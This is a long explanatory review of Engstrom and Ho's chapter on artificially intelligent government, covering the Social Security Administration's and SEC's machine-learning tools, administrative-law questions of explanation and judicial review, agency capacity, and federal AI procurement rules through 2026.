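# Engstrom and Ho's "Artificially Intelligent Government: A Review and Agenda"

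## The chapter and the government tools it reviews

*Artificially Intelligent Government* is a chapter by Stanford law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel E. Ho on the use of artificial intelligence by government agencies. It appeared in June 2021 in the *Research Handbook on Big Data Law*. Many commentators had written about how the state should govern AI, but fewer had looked at what happens when an agency uses it to help decide who gets a disability benefit or whose stock trades to investigate. The chapter reviews the scholarship on such uses and sets out an agenda for further work.

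The chapter came out of a larger study of how the federal government was using AI, commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures. In 2019 Engstrom and Ho, with Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, led a team of about three dozen lawyers and computer scientists. They published the results in February 2020 as *Government by Algorithm* (the "2020 report"). The same month, the four complained in a newspaper essay, *What To Do About Artificially Intelligent Government*, that the White House was drawing up a national AI policy with no rules for agencies' own use of the technology. Engstrom and Ho reused the phrase "artificially intelligent government" in their chapter's title. Between the essay and the chapter, they wrote a law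 review article, *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (the "2020 article"), which works out the legal argument in detail for two agencies.

These works all use some American legal terms. Congress passes statutes and leaves much of the work of carrying them out to agencies. The Social Security Administration, for example, pays disability benefits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets. Adjudication is the process by which an agency decides an individual case, such as a claim for benefits. Enforcement is the agency's choice of whom to inspect, audit, investigate or charge, and the action that follows. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the procedures for agency action and the terms on which courts review it. For many general rules, it requires notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public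 comments and answers them. Agencies must follow administrative law, whose core is the APA, as well as the Constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection.

### The argument of the chapter

Engstrom and Ho begin with early signs that new AI tools are changing how government works, in fields as different as patent classification and environmental monitoring. They argue that these tools differ from earlier government computing. According to the 2020 report, the "expert systems" of the 1960s and 1970s ran on if-then rules that specialists had helped write. A machine-learning model may weigh hundreds or thousands of variables, and its own engineers may not fully understand how it reached a result. Even when they can write out the rule, it may not match any explanation of the world that a person would recognize. Agencies have also brought the new tools closer to government decisions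 about punishing or paying people.

The chapter then discusses reason-giving. Under public law, officials are supposed to explain their decisions, but some models are hard to explain. Engstrom and Ho expect that courts and agencies will have to resolve this conflict mostly under administrative law, and less under the Constitution. They next discuss state capacity, which is the staff, skills, data and systems a government needs to carry out its policies. They want technical experts inside agencies, partly to narrow the gap with private industry and partly to support what they call "internal" due process, meaning checks from within the agency, such as staff demanding reasons before they act on a model's output.

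The chapter's last challenge begins with gaming, in which a regulated firm may learn to change the data an algorithm receives without changing its own conduct. A contractor that builds a tool may also have its own interests. Engstrom and Ho connect these problems to the tools' uneven effects on different groups and to the legitimacy of a government that relies on the tools. They end by cautiously supporting adoption.

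Engstrom and Ho also criticize earlier scholarship for focusing on constitutional doctrine and a few uses, above all the risk scores that courts consult in criminal cases. They are blunter in the 2020 article, where they describe most of the literature as "untethered from the actual state of technology". Their footnotes cite Eugene Volokh's thought experiment about robot judges and studies by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr that deal mostly with tools agencies might one day adopt.

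How far the complaint holds depends partly on what counts as AI. The 2020 article uses the term only for models that learn from data to make predictions. It leaves out simple process automation, such as software that handles benefit applications digitally, and conventional statistics, such as a regression meant to establish a cause. Engstrom and Ho concede in a footnote that their definition may also leave out the rule-based systems that many state agencies used to automate benefit decisions. Other scholars had already written about those systems, and people had sued over them. Engstrom and Ho reply that the lawsuits concerned grossly deficient notice by mail and harsh fines after very short deadlines, and had little to do with unexplainable models. The distinction is fair in a study of opaque models, but readers who want to know how automation has gone wrong for benefit claimants also need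 the older literature.

### The survey of 2019

To survey federal agencies' use of AI, researchers for the 2020 report started with a directory of roughly 300 federal bodies. They excluded those with fewer than 400 employees, and also military and intelligence organizations, about which reliable public information is scarce. That left 142 agencies. Between January and August 2019, they searched the web and sources such as congressional testimony and press releases for signs that each agency had used AI in a core function or considered doing so. They found such signs at 64 agencies (45%) and counted 157 separate uses.

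Sources differ slightly on the number of agencies. The 2020 article gives "roughly 140". The Stanford Daily's *Researchers discuss use of artificial intelligence in government agencies* (2020), which covers a campus talk held before the report's release, gives 120 and the same 45%. The report's own numbers are consistent, since 64 is 45% of 142 but would be 53% of 120.

The 45% includes agencies that had only planned a tool, and just 53 of the 157 uses were in full operation. Agency staff had built 84 of the 157 in-house, which surprised the authors because much of the literature had concentrated on algorithms that governments buy from contractors. The team's computer scientists rated only 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated, though they lacked the documentation to judge 61%. Engstrom and colleagues attribute 70% of the uses to about 7% of the agencies. That figure probably counts each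 department as a single agency, since the top ten agencies and subagencies on their list account for only 77 uses.

### Disability claims at the Social Security Administration

Seven of the uses were at the Social Security Administration, which the 2020 report ranks as the most advanced of the adjudicating agencies. In 2016 it received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and almost 700,000 reached the hearing stage. A claimant first applies through a state office, which decides the claim and can reconsider it. After a second refusal, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who considers the case afresh, and can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council. The wait for a hearing could exceed two years, and the result depended heavily on the judge. In one region in 2018, according to the 2020 article, one judge granted 8% of claims and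 another 98%. Offices assign cases to judges at random, and the authors found that chance could not explain the spread in grant rates.

The Appeals Council used case clustering to suggest the order in which reviewers handled their cases. Cases reached reviewers at random, so a reviewer had to jump from one body of law to another within a policy that the agency had mapped as a tree of about 2,000 case types. The Council grouped cases by the claimant's age, impairments and home state with a latent class model, a statistical method that sorts records by similar traits. Each reviewer then received a suggested order that put similar cases together. Reviewers kept the same set of cases because the agency was wary of labor disputes over unequal workloads.

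A second application predicts which claims will be easy to grant, at two stages. When a claim first comes in, a model scores it on factors such as medical history, treatment and clinical findings. The scores are used to identify claims that the agency will probably grant and for which staff can gather the evidence quickly. These claims go to a special unit in the state office, under a program called Quick Disability Determination. Since 2010, examiners in that unit have been able to grant a claim without consulting a medical expert, but they must still consult one before denying a claim.

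At the hearing stage another model searches the claims that have already failed on reconsideration for those likely to succeed after all. It is a naive Bayes classifier. From past cases it learns how common each trait is among granted claims, and it scores a new claim by multiplication:

P(grant | age, impairment) ∝ P(grant) × P(age | grant) × P(impairment | grant)

The classifier makes the same calculation for the other possible outcomes and compares the results. The multiplication treats age and impairment as unrelated once the outcome is known. This is a strong assumption, since older claimants tend to have different ailments from younger ones. Claims with a high score move up the queue, and specialized teams check whether they can be granted without a full hearing. The agency did not show the probabilities to the adjudicators.

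Insight, the most ambitious of the agency's tools, checks draft decisions. Its principal developer was Kurt Glaze, a lawyer who had spent years deciding cases at the agency before he turned to programming. The software takes the claimant's details from the case management system, then analyzes the draft. Most drafts follow a standard template, which makes the findings easier to locate. Insight checks the findings against more than 30 "quality flags". Some are simple, such as a flag for citing a regulation that does not exist. More complex flags include one that compares the physical capacity the draft attributes to the claimant with the demands of a job as described in the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

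Many of the flags combine two methods. A hand-written rule looks for fixed wording, and a classifier trained on fairly few examples can be used where the wording varies. The developers included a flag only if it was right more than 80% of the time. One impairment misread from a scanned page may still set off several false flags. By the time of the 2020 report, staff had used Insight about 200,000 times at the Appeals Council, where it was voluntary, and about 70,000 times at the hearing level, where the agency required it for fully favorable decisions. The agency reported faster work and fewer errors from both clustering and Insight, but these results came largely from staff who had chosen to use them.

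### Insider trading and investment advisers at the SEC

Two of the SEC's tools help it decide where to look for insider trading, which is trading on important information that the market does not yet have. The Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System, or ARTEMIS, looks for repeat offenders. The 2020 article describes a process that typically starts with a company whose stock has moved sharply. Companies must announce major events on Form 8-K, and one program sorts these forms by type of event, such as a takeover, the dismissal of a chief executive or a ruling on a new drug. A second program flags the events that may warrant investigation, and an examiner reviews the results.

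If the examiner remains suspicious, staff send brokers a "bluesheet" request for detailed records of who traded the stock and when. ARTEMIS compares these records with those from all earlier requests and picks out trading that does not fit the general pattern or the trader's own history. It has no labels showing which past trades were legal or illegal, and the SEC cannot supply them reliably because it knows only about the insider traders it has caught.

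The Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System, or ATLAS, uses the same kind of records to find first-time offenders, who are harder to spot. SEC staff chose about half a dozen features of each trade for the model. The agency has not published them, but the 2020 article, based on an interview with staff, suggests they might include how often the person trades the stock, how large the trade was for that person and how soon an announcement followed.

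ATLAS then divides the traders into those who lost money and those who made it. It trains a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the boundary of a single group, on the losers alone. It then treats winners who fall outside that boundary as suspicious. The reasoning is that people who lost money probably had no tip, so their trades show ordinary behavior, and winners who were merely lucky or shrewd should look much the same. The method needs no list of proven offenders. But like ARTEMIS, it is limited to trades for which staff had already requested bluesheets, so its standard of normal trading comes from trades that had already attracted attention.

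Another model rates investment advisers. Advisers who manage more than $25 million must file a yearly disclosure, Form ADV, much of it in free text. Software extracts the text and divides it into sections. A topic model counts the words in each document, ignoring their order, and infers themes from words that tend to appear together. The themes and information that SEC staff have gathered in interviews and site visits then go into a random forest, a model that uses the most common result from many decision trees. The developers trained the forest on past filings by advisers whom staff had referred for enforcement. It rates each adviser as high, medium or low risk, and enforcement staff receive the high-risk ratings with a breakdown of how much each feature contributed. In 2020 those staff still decided whether to open a case.

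### Federal use in 2026

Agencies now publish much of what researchers had to search for in 2019. An executive order from the last days of the first Trump administration led to yearly inventories of AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into statute in 2022, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees the agencies, released the latest consolidated inventory on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory excludes military uses and those of the intelligence agencies. Agencies had already retired roughly 9% of the listed uses, according to FedScoop.

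Reports of the growth in federal AI use since 2024 differ because they start from different totals. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69%, which is consistent with FedScoop's count of 2,133 uses for 2024. Brookings notes that agencies report on themselves, some offices are unsure what to include, and some uses have no identifier for tracking them from year to year. Firmer evidence of growth comes from *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit office, which found that reported uses at the same 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. None of these totals is comparable with the 157 uses in the 2020 report, which relied on an outside search and a narrower definition of AI.

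Common uses now include summarizing text and answering questions through chatbots, alongside the predictive modeling that dominated in 2019. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 systems, some of which help process benefits, Natalie Oliverio reports in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). In the 2020 article, Engstrom and Ho imagined going further, with a language model that would predict the wording, legal authority and evidence of a benefits decision, which they called "auto-complete for law". The published totals do not show whether any agency now lets a model draft its decisions, or how closely staff check the output. Checking takes staff time, and in October 2026 an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, K. Sophie Will reports in *Keeping a human in the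 AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026).

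## Explaining algorithmic decisions under administrative law

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an American agency that decides a case after a formal hearing to state its findings and its reasons for them. The Supreme Court has held that an agency must also give a reasoned explanation when it sets policy. A claimant who knows the reasons can dispute them, and a court can check them against the statute. But a machine-learning model may produce a score that nobody can explain. Engstrom and Ho raise this conflict in the chapter, and in the 2020 article they consider what a court would do if someone challenged one of these tools.

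The conflict is hard to avoid because the same tools could also make government less arbitrary. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) notes that AI could reduce inconsistent decisions by low-level officials, but that its opacity and reliance on unintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law.

### What counts as an explanation

A decision-level explanation gives the data used in a single case, the result and the main factors behind it. A fuller version also identifies the smallest change in the data that would have altered the result, and explains why similar cases came out differently. A system-level explanation describes the tool as a whole, including its purpose, its data and the choices its developers made. It may show that the developers designed the tool sensibly without explaining why any particular claimant lost.

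Access to source code may not be enough to explain an algorithmic decision. Engstrom and Ho describe a facial recognition model whose code looks flawless but which makes more errors on people with darker skin because its training data included too few of them. Agencies often cannot release the data that would reveal such a problem. The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, protects disability claimants' records. Engstrom and Ho conclude that outsiders will have to combine several partial explanations.

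How much an agency can explain depends on the model it chooses. The classifier that the Social Security Administration used at the hearing stage multiplies probabilities, so a comparison of two outcomes turns into a sum when written in logarithms:

log [P(grant | age, impairment) / P(denial | age, impairment)] = log [P(grant) / P(denial)] + log [P(age | grant) / P(age | denial)] + log [P(impairment | grant) / P(impairment | denial)]

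The term for age is positive if the claimant's age is more common among granted claims than among denied ones. Staff could therefore tell the claimant how much her age had counted, but a large neural network has no such simple breakdown. Staff would still have to show that the law allowed them to rely on age, because listing the factors in a decision does not legally justify using them.

Researchers have developed ways to rank a complex model's inputs by their influence on its output, or to generate a written justification of that output. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) argues that these techniques are often too complex, uncertain or restricted for policymakers and the law. Language models can write a justification on request, but it may not give the real reason for the output. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, compares this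 to pretext, where an agency defends a decision with a reason other than its real one.

In 2020 Engstrom and Ho called explainable AI a frontier challenge for computer science. They argued that if a model's own engineers cannot understand it, a judge or a member of the public with sixty days to comment is even less likely to.

### Why administrative law comes first

Engstrom and Ho expect administrative law to matter more than the Constitution. Their first reason is constitutional avoidance. Courts prefer not to decide a constitutional question if they can settle the case on another ground, often a statute. For federal agencies, the APA usually provides that ground, since it allows courts to set aside decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to the agency's own statute.

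Constitutional claims are also hard to win. A company that accuses an agency of singling it out generally has to show a forbidden motive, such as racial bias. A claimant who wants more procedural protection has to show that the likely benefit justifies the burden on the government. Administrative law, by contrast, has separate requirements for benefit decisions, enforcement and regulations, so it can fit the task an agency uses a model for.

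The argument is strongest for federal agencies. The APA does not bind the states, and people who sued over Michigan's automated benefit systems relied on due process. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, adds that local agencies may face little administrative law at all. Even for federal agencies, the argument shows only which law a court would probably consider first, and a court may never examine the tool.

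### Obstacles to judicial review

Benefit claimants can usually go to court over a refusal, but they have little reason to challenge a model that only affected how fast the agency handled their claims. Under Quick Disability Determination, a claimant who receives a fast grant has nothing to contest. A claimant who is passed over by the model and later refused by the agency will want the court to reverse the refusal. In *Webb v. Colvin* (2013), a federal court in Texas rejected a complaint that a judge had wrongly declined to consider a case for faster handling, because the judge's choice had not affected the final decision. Engstrom and Ho expect courts to treat the model's errors as harmless for the same reason.

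Claimants who eventually win after the model passed them over have a better case. They are the people the model is most likely to have misclassified, and they may have borrowed money or gone without while they waited. Engstrom and Ho think these claimants might have standing to sue. However, the claimants would receive back pay, so a court might not give much weight to the delay.

Enforcement decisions have stronger protection from judicial review. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution objected that the Food and Drug Administration had refused to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Courts can review such a decision where Congress has made enforcement mandatory and set a standard for it. A court could then require an agency to explain the structure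 of its algorithm, or even its exact specification, but such statutes are rare. Courts may also intervene when an agency abandons its duties altogether, but using a tool that only narrows the list of targets would not normally count as abandonment.

Engstrom and Ho find a paradox in the reasons for presuming that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. One reason is that agencies know better than judges how to spend a limited budget, and using an algorithm does not change that. Another is that judges may be unable to reconstruct why an agency left a particular violator alone. The Court observed in *Chaney* that agency action gives judges a "focus for judicial review", which inaction often does not. An algorithm might provide that focus, because its developers typically have to specify an objective function, a formula for what the model should maximize or minimize.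 The formula puts in writing priorities that investigators might otherwise apply case by case.

Suppose an environmental agency ranked factories by giving three points for each late report and one point for each ton of illegal discharge. A judge could ask whether Congress meant paperwork to count for so much. If the agency instead used a neural network trained on past cases, the network's priorities might be harder to reconstruct than those of the agency's investigators. The judge might then review the simple formula but not the network, which would give an agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits a reason to choose the network even though it understood it less well.

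The problem depends partly on which explanation the judge demands. People choose even an opaque network's objective, training data and cutoff score, and a court could examine those choices without knowing why the network ranked one factory above another. Clearer models would not overcome the argument from expertise, though, and Engstrom points to further obstacles. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that people generally lack standing to challenge the government's failure to prosecute someone else. In 2018, a federal appeals court refused to review a Federal Election Commission decision that cited limited resources, even though a statute expressly provided for review.

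A company that an agency does pursue must wait to challenge that decision in court. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the company could not yet challenge the Federal Trade Commission's decision to issue a complaint because the decision was not final. The cost of defending the case did not count as a legal injury. If a faulty risk rating led the SEC to pursue an investment adviser, the adviser might win on the merits but would have no remedy for the expense. If the adviser lost, it could then object to the rating, but a court could call the error harmless because the adviser had broken the law anyway.

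Engstrom and Ho learned in interviews that some agency officials had piloted AI in particular areas because they expected little scrutiny from courts there.

### When a model needs notice and comment

A challenger could also argue that the model is itself a rule and that the agency should have invited public comment before adopting it. The APA requires public comment for "legislative" rules but exempts policy statements and internal procedures. Courts consider whether a policy binds agency staff, how far it changes people's rights and how much it adds to existing law.

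It is hard to predict when courts will treat an agency's action as a legislative rule. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a model the Environmental Protection Agency used to predict levels of hazardous waste was a legislative rule, although the agency called it one of many tools. In 2007 the same court found no legislative rule in the agency's agreements not to take action against livestock operations while it developed a way to measure their emissions.

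Quick Disability Determination went through notice and comment because it required changes to procedural rules. In its notice, the Social Security Administration listed the kinds of factors the model would use and said the model would select claims with a "high degree of probability" of disability, but gave no further detail. Engstrom and Ho are unsure whether this was enough. The cutoff binds staff in that it moves claims to the special unit, and a quick grant matters to someone without an income. But the unit still decides each claim, and the eligibility criteria stay the same.

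Engstrom and Ho compare the quick program with "the grid", a table that the agency adopted in the 1970s. An adjudicator establishes facts about the claimant, such as age and past work, and then uses the table to determine whether she qualifies. The agency put the grid through notice and comment, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The grid's contents were public, but the agency's notice for the quick program did not disclose how the model weighed the factors.

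For future tools, Engstrom and Ho suggest three factors. The first is how far people still make the decision. If reviewers lack the time or independence to disagree with a model, their formal power to do so should not exempt it from notice and comment. The cutoff also matters. Suppose a model gives each case a probability p and flags it for human review when p is at least t. At t = 0 it flags everything, which is equivalent to having no model. As t approaches 1, reviewers see fewer cases, and the model in effect disposes of the others if nobody looks at them. In symbols, the best cutoff minimizes

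C(t) = a × FP(t) + b × FN(t)

Here FP is the number of cases the model flags wrongly, FN is the number it misses, and a and b are the social costs of each error. Engineers can estimate the number of errors, but the costs involve value judgments, such as how bad a delayed benefit is compared with an hour of wasted staff time. Engstrom and Ho think public comment may be most useful on questions of this kind.

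The second factor is who gains and who loses. For example, quick determinations were available only for claims filed electronically, so people who applied on paper could not benefit. The third is the agency's task. Engstrom and Ho would require comment more readily in adjudication, where claimants have an interest in knowing the criteria, than in enforcement, where disclosure could help violators avoid detection. They would not require it for a tool that only groups similar cases in a reviewer's queue. They acknowledge that the factors leave many specific cases unclear.

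Notice and comment also suits finished rules better than models that keep changing. For example, as the SEC refers more advisers for enforcement, its rating model learns from the new cases and may come to differ from the one the public commented on. Engstrom notes that an agency can normally change a rule only by repeating the process, which would discourage frequent improvements.

A court may stop the use of an algorithm without judging its quality, as happened in Arkansas. Nurses there used to assess how many hours of home care people with disabilities should receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The state then switched to an algorithm, and recipients sued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Their legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout. In 2018 a state trial court ordered the agency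 to stop using the algorithm because the agency had not notified recipients of the change, as state law required.

Engstrom and Ho take the reliance on procedure as a sign that courts and litigants lack the capacity to examine such tools. They may be right, but the Arkansas case is weak evidence about opaque models. Engstrom later described the state's algorithm as crude and listed Arkansas among states whose problems often involved simple if-then rules that a person could follow on paper. Courts also often prefer a narrow procedural ground when one is available. The drawback of such a ruling for recipients is that an agency can correct a failure of notice and then adopt the same formula again.

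### Due process and the adequacy of existing law

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made an influential case for stronger protection in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Courts decide how much process the Constitution requires by weighing a person's interest and the value of an extra safeguard against the government's interest, including cost. Citron objected that this focuses on one case at a time, while an automated system may decide thousands or millions. If having experts examine a model cost $500,000, the expense would look excessive in a dispute over a few months of benefits, but it would come to only 50 cents per claim across a million claims.

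Engstrom and Ho accept the point about scale but doubt that due process will help much in practice. A court might see little value in letting each claimant question Social Security's easy-grant model, because expert witnesses are expensive and back pay is available. Claimants also have little incentive to pay for an investigation that would mostly benefit others. But Engstrom and Ho support broader remedies. If Insight, the software that checks draft decisions, consistently misread a limitation common among people with chronic back pain, they would let a claimant seek a correction to the software as well as her own benefits. This would answer part of Citron's objection, though someone would first have to discover the pattern.

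Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more confident in existing law. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argued that agencies could use machine learning within established constitutional and administrative principles, provided they did so responsibly. Their *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the duty to explain, since an agency can justify a tool's general design and show that it serves a lawful purpose. Automation is also familiar by now. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese points out that few people think twice about applying for unemployment benefits on a government website.

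Engstrom and Ho reply to Coglianese and Lehr that a close look at tools already in use shows a "checkerboard" of accountability. The two pairs may disagree less about what courts would permit than about whether meeting that standard is enough. A system can satisfy current law partly because nobody can challenge it. Engstrom later came close to Coglianese and Lehr's prediction, writing that the Supreme Court would probably approve even an opaque benefits model if the agency had described its data and general approach through notice and comment.

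### Litigation, legislation and executive rules

In his 2024 essay, Engstrom argues that accountability for most government AI will be "litigated, not legislated". He is responding to critics who fear a secretive state that treats poor people and minorities unfairly and leaves too little room for empathy. Frank Pasquale, whom Engstrom cites, has continued to raise the concern about secrecy. His *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025) warns that AI evaluations of people may impose benefits and burdens in opaque and unaccountable ways. Reformers have called for bans on some uses, licenses for algorithms, public source code and mandatory impact assessments.

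Engstrom doubts that legislatures will go so far. They would have to define what they were regulating, and a New York City task force spent weeks trying to decide whether its work covered Excel spreadsheets. A narrow definition would miss simple systems that have caused serious harm, while a broad one would cover most of what government does. The effects of automation are also mixed, so supporters can respond to each scandal by pointing to a success. Engstrom expects judges to adapt existing law case by case, except in a few areas such as facial recognition.

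Engstrom also argues that the critics are asking for more than public law has ever required. Engstrom and Haim (2023), in *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design*, already observed that AI was moving into areas where people have long tolerated incomplete legal accountability. Courts defer especially to agencies' scientific and predictive judgments. The Supreme Court repeated this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway, not AI. Engstrom warns that agencies might keep worse methods to avoid scrutiny if judges demanded more only of algorithms, and that demanding more of every decision could slow government down.

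Engstrom and Ho consider several ways to adapt the law. Courts could relax *Chaney*, though limiting the change to algorithms might discourage agencies from using them. They could require notice and comment when a model's output determines a decision, but not when an official is free to reject it. They could also defer to agencies that follow good practice in designing and testing their tools. That option became harder in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

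Engstrom anticipates the objection that waiting for courts is dangerous, because regulators at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know more it may be too entrenched to change. He calls the court-led process "decidedly second-best", but answers that judges will soon be making the important decisions anyway, and that experts who hold out for a complete overhaul may have no influence on them. This is a good reason to help judges, but it does not remove the barriers that he and Ho described in 2020. If few challenges reach a court, litigation will leave many tools unexamined.

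In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's instructions on agencies' use of AI with a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It applies stricter requirements to "high-impact" uses, where a model's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. For these uses, agencies must test the AI before deploying it, assess its impact and monitor it. Where appropriate, they must give people access to human review and a chance to appeal.

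Haim (2024) described an "internal law" of algorithms emerging from informal federal documents. A December 2024 report for the Administrative Conference (ACUS 2024) recommended a transparent and fairly consistent framework across the public sector. It cited Canada, where since 2019 an agency's obligations have increased with the assessed risk of its system. The American memorandum also bases its requirements on a tool's likely effects, but a later administration can replace it without congressional approval.

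## State capacity: building, buying and testing AI

If courts rarely examine an agency's models, the agency has to examine them itself. Engstrom and Ho argue that this requires in-house technical experts and data they can use. They think standard accounts of state capacity overlook how such experts can narrow the gap with private industry and support "internal" due process.

### Expertise and data inside the agency

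An agency must keep adjusting a model after buying it. In their 2020 article, Engstrom and Ho describe how developers repeatedly revise a tool as staff try it and as regulated companies change their behavior. General-purpose software may also work poorly for a specialized job. Engstrom and Ho's example is word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In a set trained on Google News, one of the ten closest matches for "insider" was "bigwig", which would not help detect insider trading. Language models have improved greatly since then, but an agency still needs someone who can tell whether a model's interpretation of a filing is correct under the securities laws.

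The SEC had money and a technical staff that it encouraged to experiment and fail. Many other agencies did not give their staff that freedom, according to the 2020 article. Data was another obstacle. Disability claimants gave the Social Security Administration much of their information, such as their previous occupation, in free text. Agencies have spent heavily on software that extracts facts from such text, and Engstrom and Ho suggest that standardizing the forms might cost less in the long run. *The AI Adoption Gap* gives similar reasons why the government lags behind the private sector, including sensitive data, undigitized records, scarce technical talent and too little funding. It predicts that the gap will widen, because most of these problems are old and unsolved.

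The case for internal due process comes from the SEC's model for rating investment advisers. The agency's technologists told the researchers that enforcement staff were often unmoved by a "high risk" rating based on dozens of pages of disclosures, and wanted to know which section had caused it and why. Because use of the tool was voluntary, the technologists had to win them over, so they worked harder on explanations. This could benefit an adviser under investigation, since courts offer little help at that stage.

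The staff had good reason to ask for more. According to the 2020 article, the weights that came with each rating used Gini importance, a standard measure for models built from decision trees. Each branch of a tree splits the training examples into two groups. A group's impurity is

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

where the three values of p are the shares of high-, medium- and low-risk advisers in it. A group with only one kind of adviser has an impurity of 0. A feature is important if splitting on it reduces impurity a lot across the whole forest. But this describes the model in general, and it does not identify the passage that raised one adviser's rating.

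Engstrom and Ho admit that this internal check is fragile. If SEC managers made the tools mandatory, or based decisions mainly on their output, the technologists would no longer have to persuade anyone. The check is also one-sided, because investigators have to act on a high rating and so question it, but have no similar reason to question a low one. At Social Security, adjudicators could not have challenged the probabilities from the model that picked out likely grants, because they did not see them. *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design* argues that sound regulation has to draw on knowledge of such internal practices.

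### Building or buying

Agency staff had built just over half of the uses in the 2020 report. Stanford HAI's *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020), a policy brief on that report, favors in-house work because it is more likely to produce tools that are lawful, consistent with policy and accountable. Social Security's Insight fits this description, since its main developer had decided disability cases himself. But few agencies could train their own large language model, and a contractor can spread the cost of development over many customers.

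The best-known argument about the risks of buying AI comes from Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019), which Engstrom and Ho cite. They argued that designing a machine-learning system involves choices about goals, values and acceptable risk, and that these choices amount to policy. When an agency buys the system as it would any other product, it leaves the choices to the vendor. The public has no say in them, and the agency may keep no record of the reasons for them.

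Suppose a state buys software to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and the vendor sets it to flag the riskiest 5%. That setting determines how many honest people will face an investigation for each fraud the state catches. The public might have had a chance to comment on this trade-off if an official had proposed it in a regulation, but it may instead be a software default that nobody at the agency has noticed.

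Building the tool in-house would not solve this problem by itself, because an agency's own programmers could choose the 5% just as quietly. In-house staff help because they can recognize the choice and bring it to someone with the authority to make it. They can do much the same for a purchased tool if the contract gives them enough information. So an agency that buys AI also needs experts, though perhaps fewer.

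Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, thinks the government has invested in the wrong skills. In *Harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, she told Congress that leaders saw digital technology as something to buy, so they developed elaborate purchasing procedures instead of hiring people who understood the technology. She observed that procurement is now as specialized and mysterious to outsiders as the inside of an AI model, which suggests that government can develop deep expertise when it chooses to.

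Agencies now get some AI without separately deciding to build or buy it. Niskanen Center's *AI in government* notes that generative AI increasingly comes inside office software that agencies have already authorized. This makes adoption easier, but it also means staff may start using a model before anyone has examined it for the task.

### Federal rules on use and procurement

The main federal rules come from two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. A White House list of memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no replacement for either. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) governs the use of AI and sets stricter requirements for high-impact uses. It applies to independent regulators such as the SEC, which an earlier executive order on government AI left out.

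Much of the memorandum concerns capacity. Each agency must name a chief AI officer. The larger agencies had 180 days to write a public strategy, with plans for obtaining good data and for recruiting, training and keeping staff who can work with AI. Agencies must share their custom-built models and code with one another unless an exception applies, such as one for security or privacy. They must also have a plan to suspend any high-impact tool that performs badly and to resume using it only once it complies. If they cannot control the risks, they must abandon the tool. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency simply for ignoring it.

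OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers how agencies buy AI. The OECD (2026) summarizes its themes as a competitive American market, performance and risk tracking, and cooperation among officials with different expertise. One aim is to avoid vendor lock-in, where an agency cannot change suppliers without losing its data or rebuilding its systems. The companion memorandum advises agencies to keep the rights to their data and to any improvements made to it, such as cleaning and labeling. It also recommends contracts that bar vendors from training commercial products on that data without permission.

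OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance with its principles in their contracts for language models. Agencies must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further with a standard contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the clause includes changes some industry groups had requested. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it lets the government run automated tests on a vendor's language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities,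 and suspend the model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safety guardrails or reduces performance.

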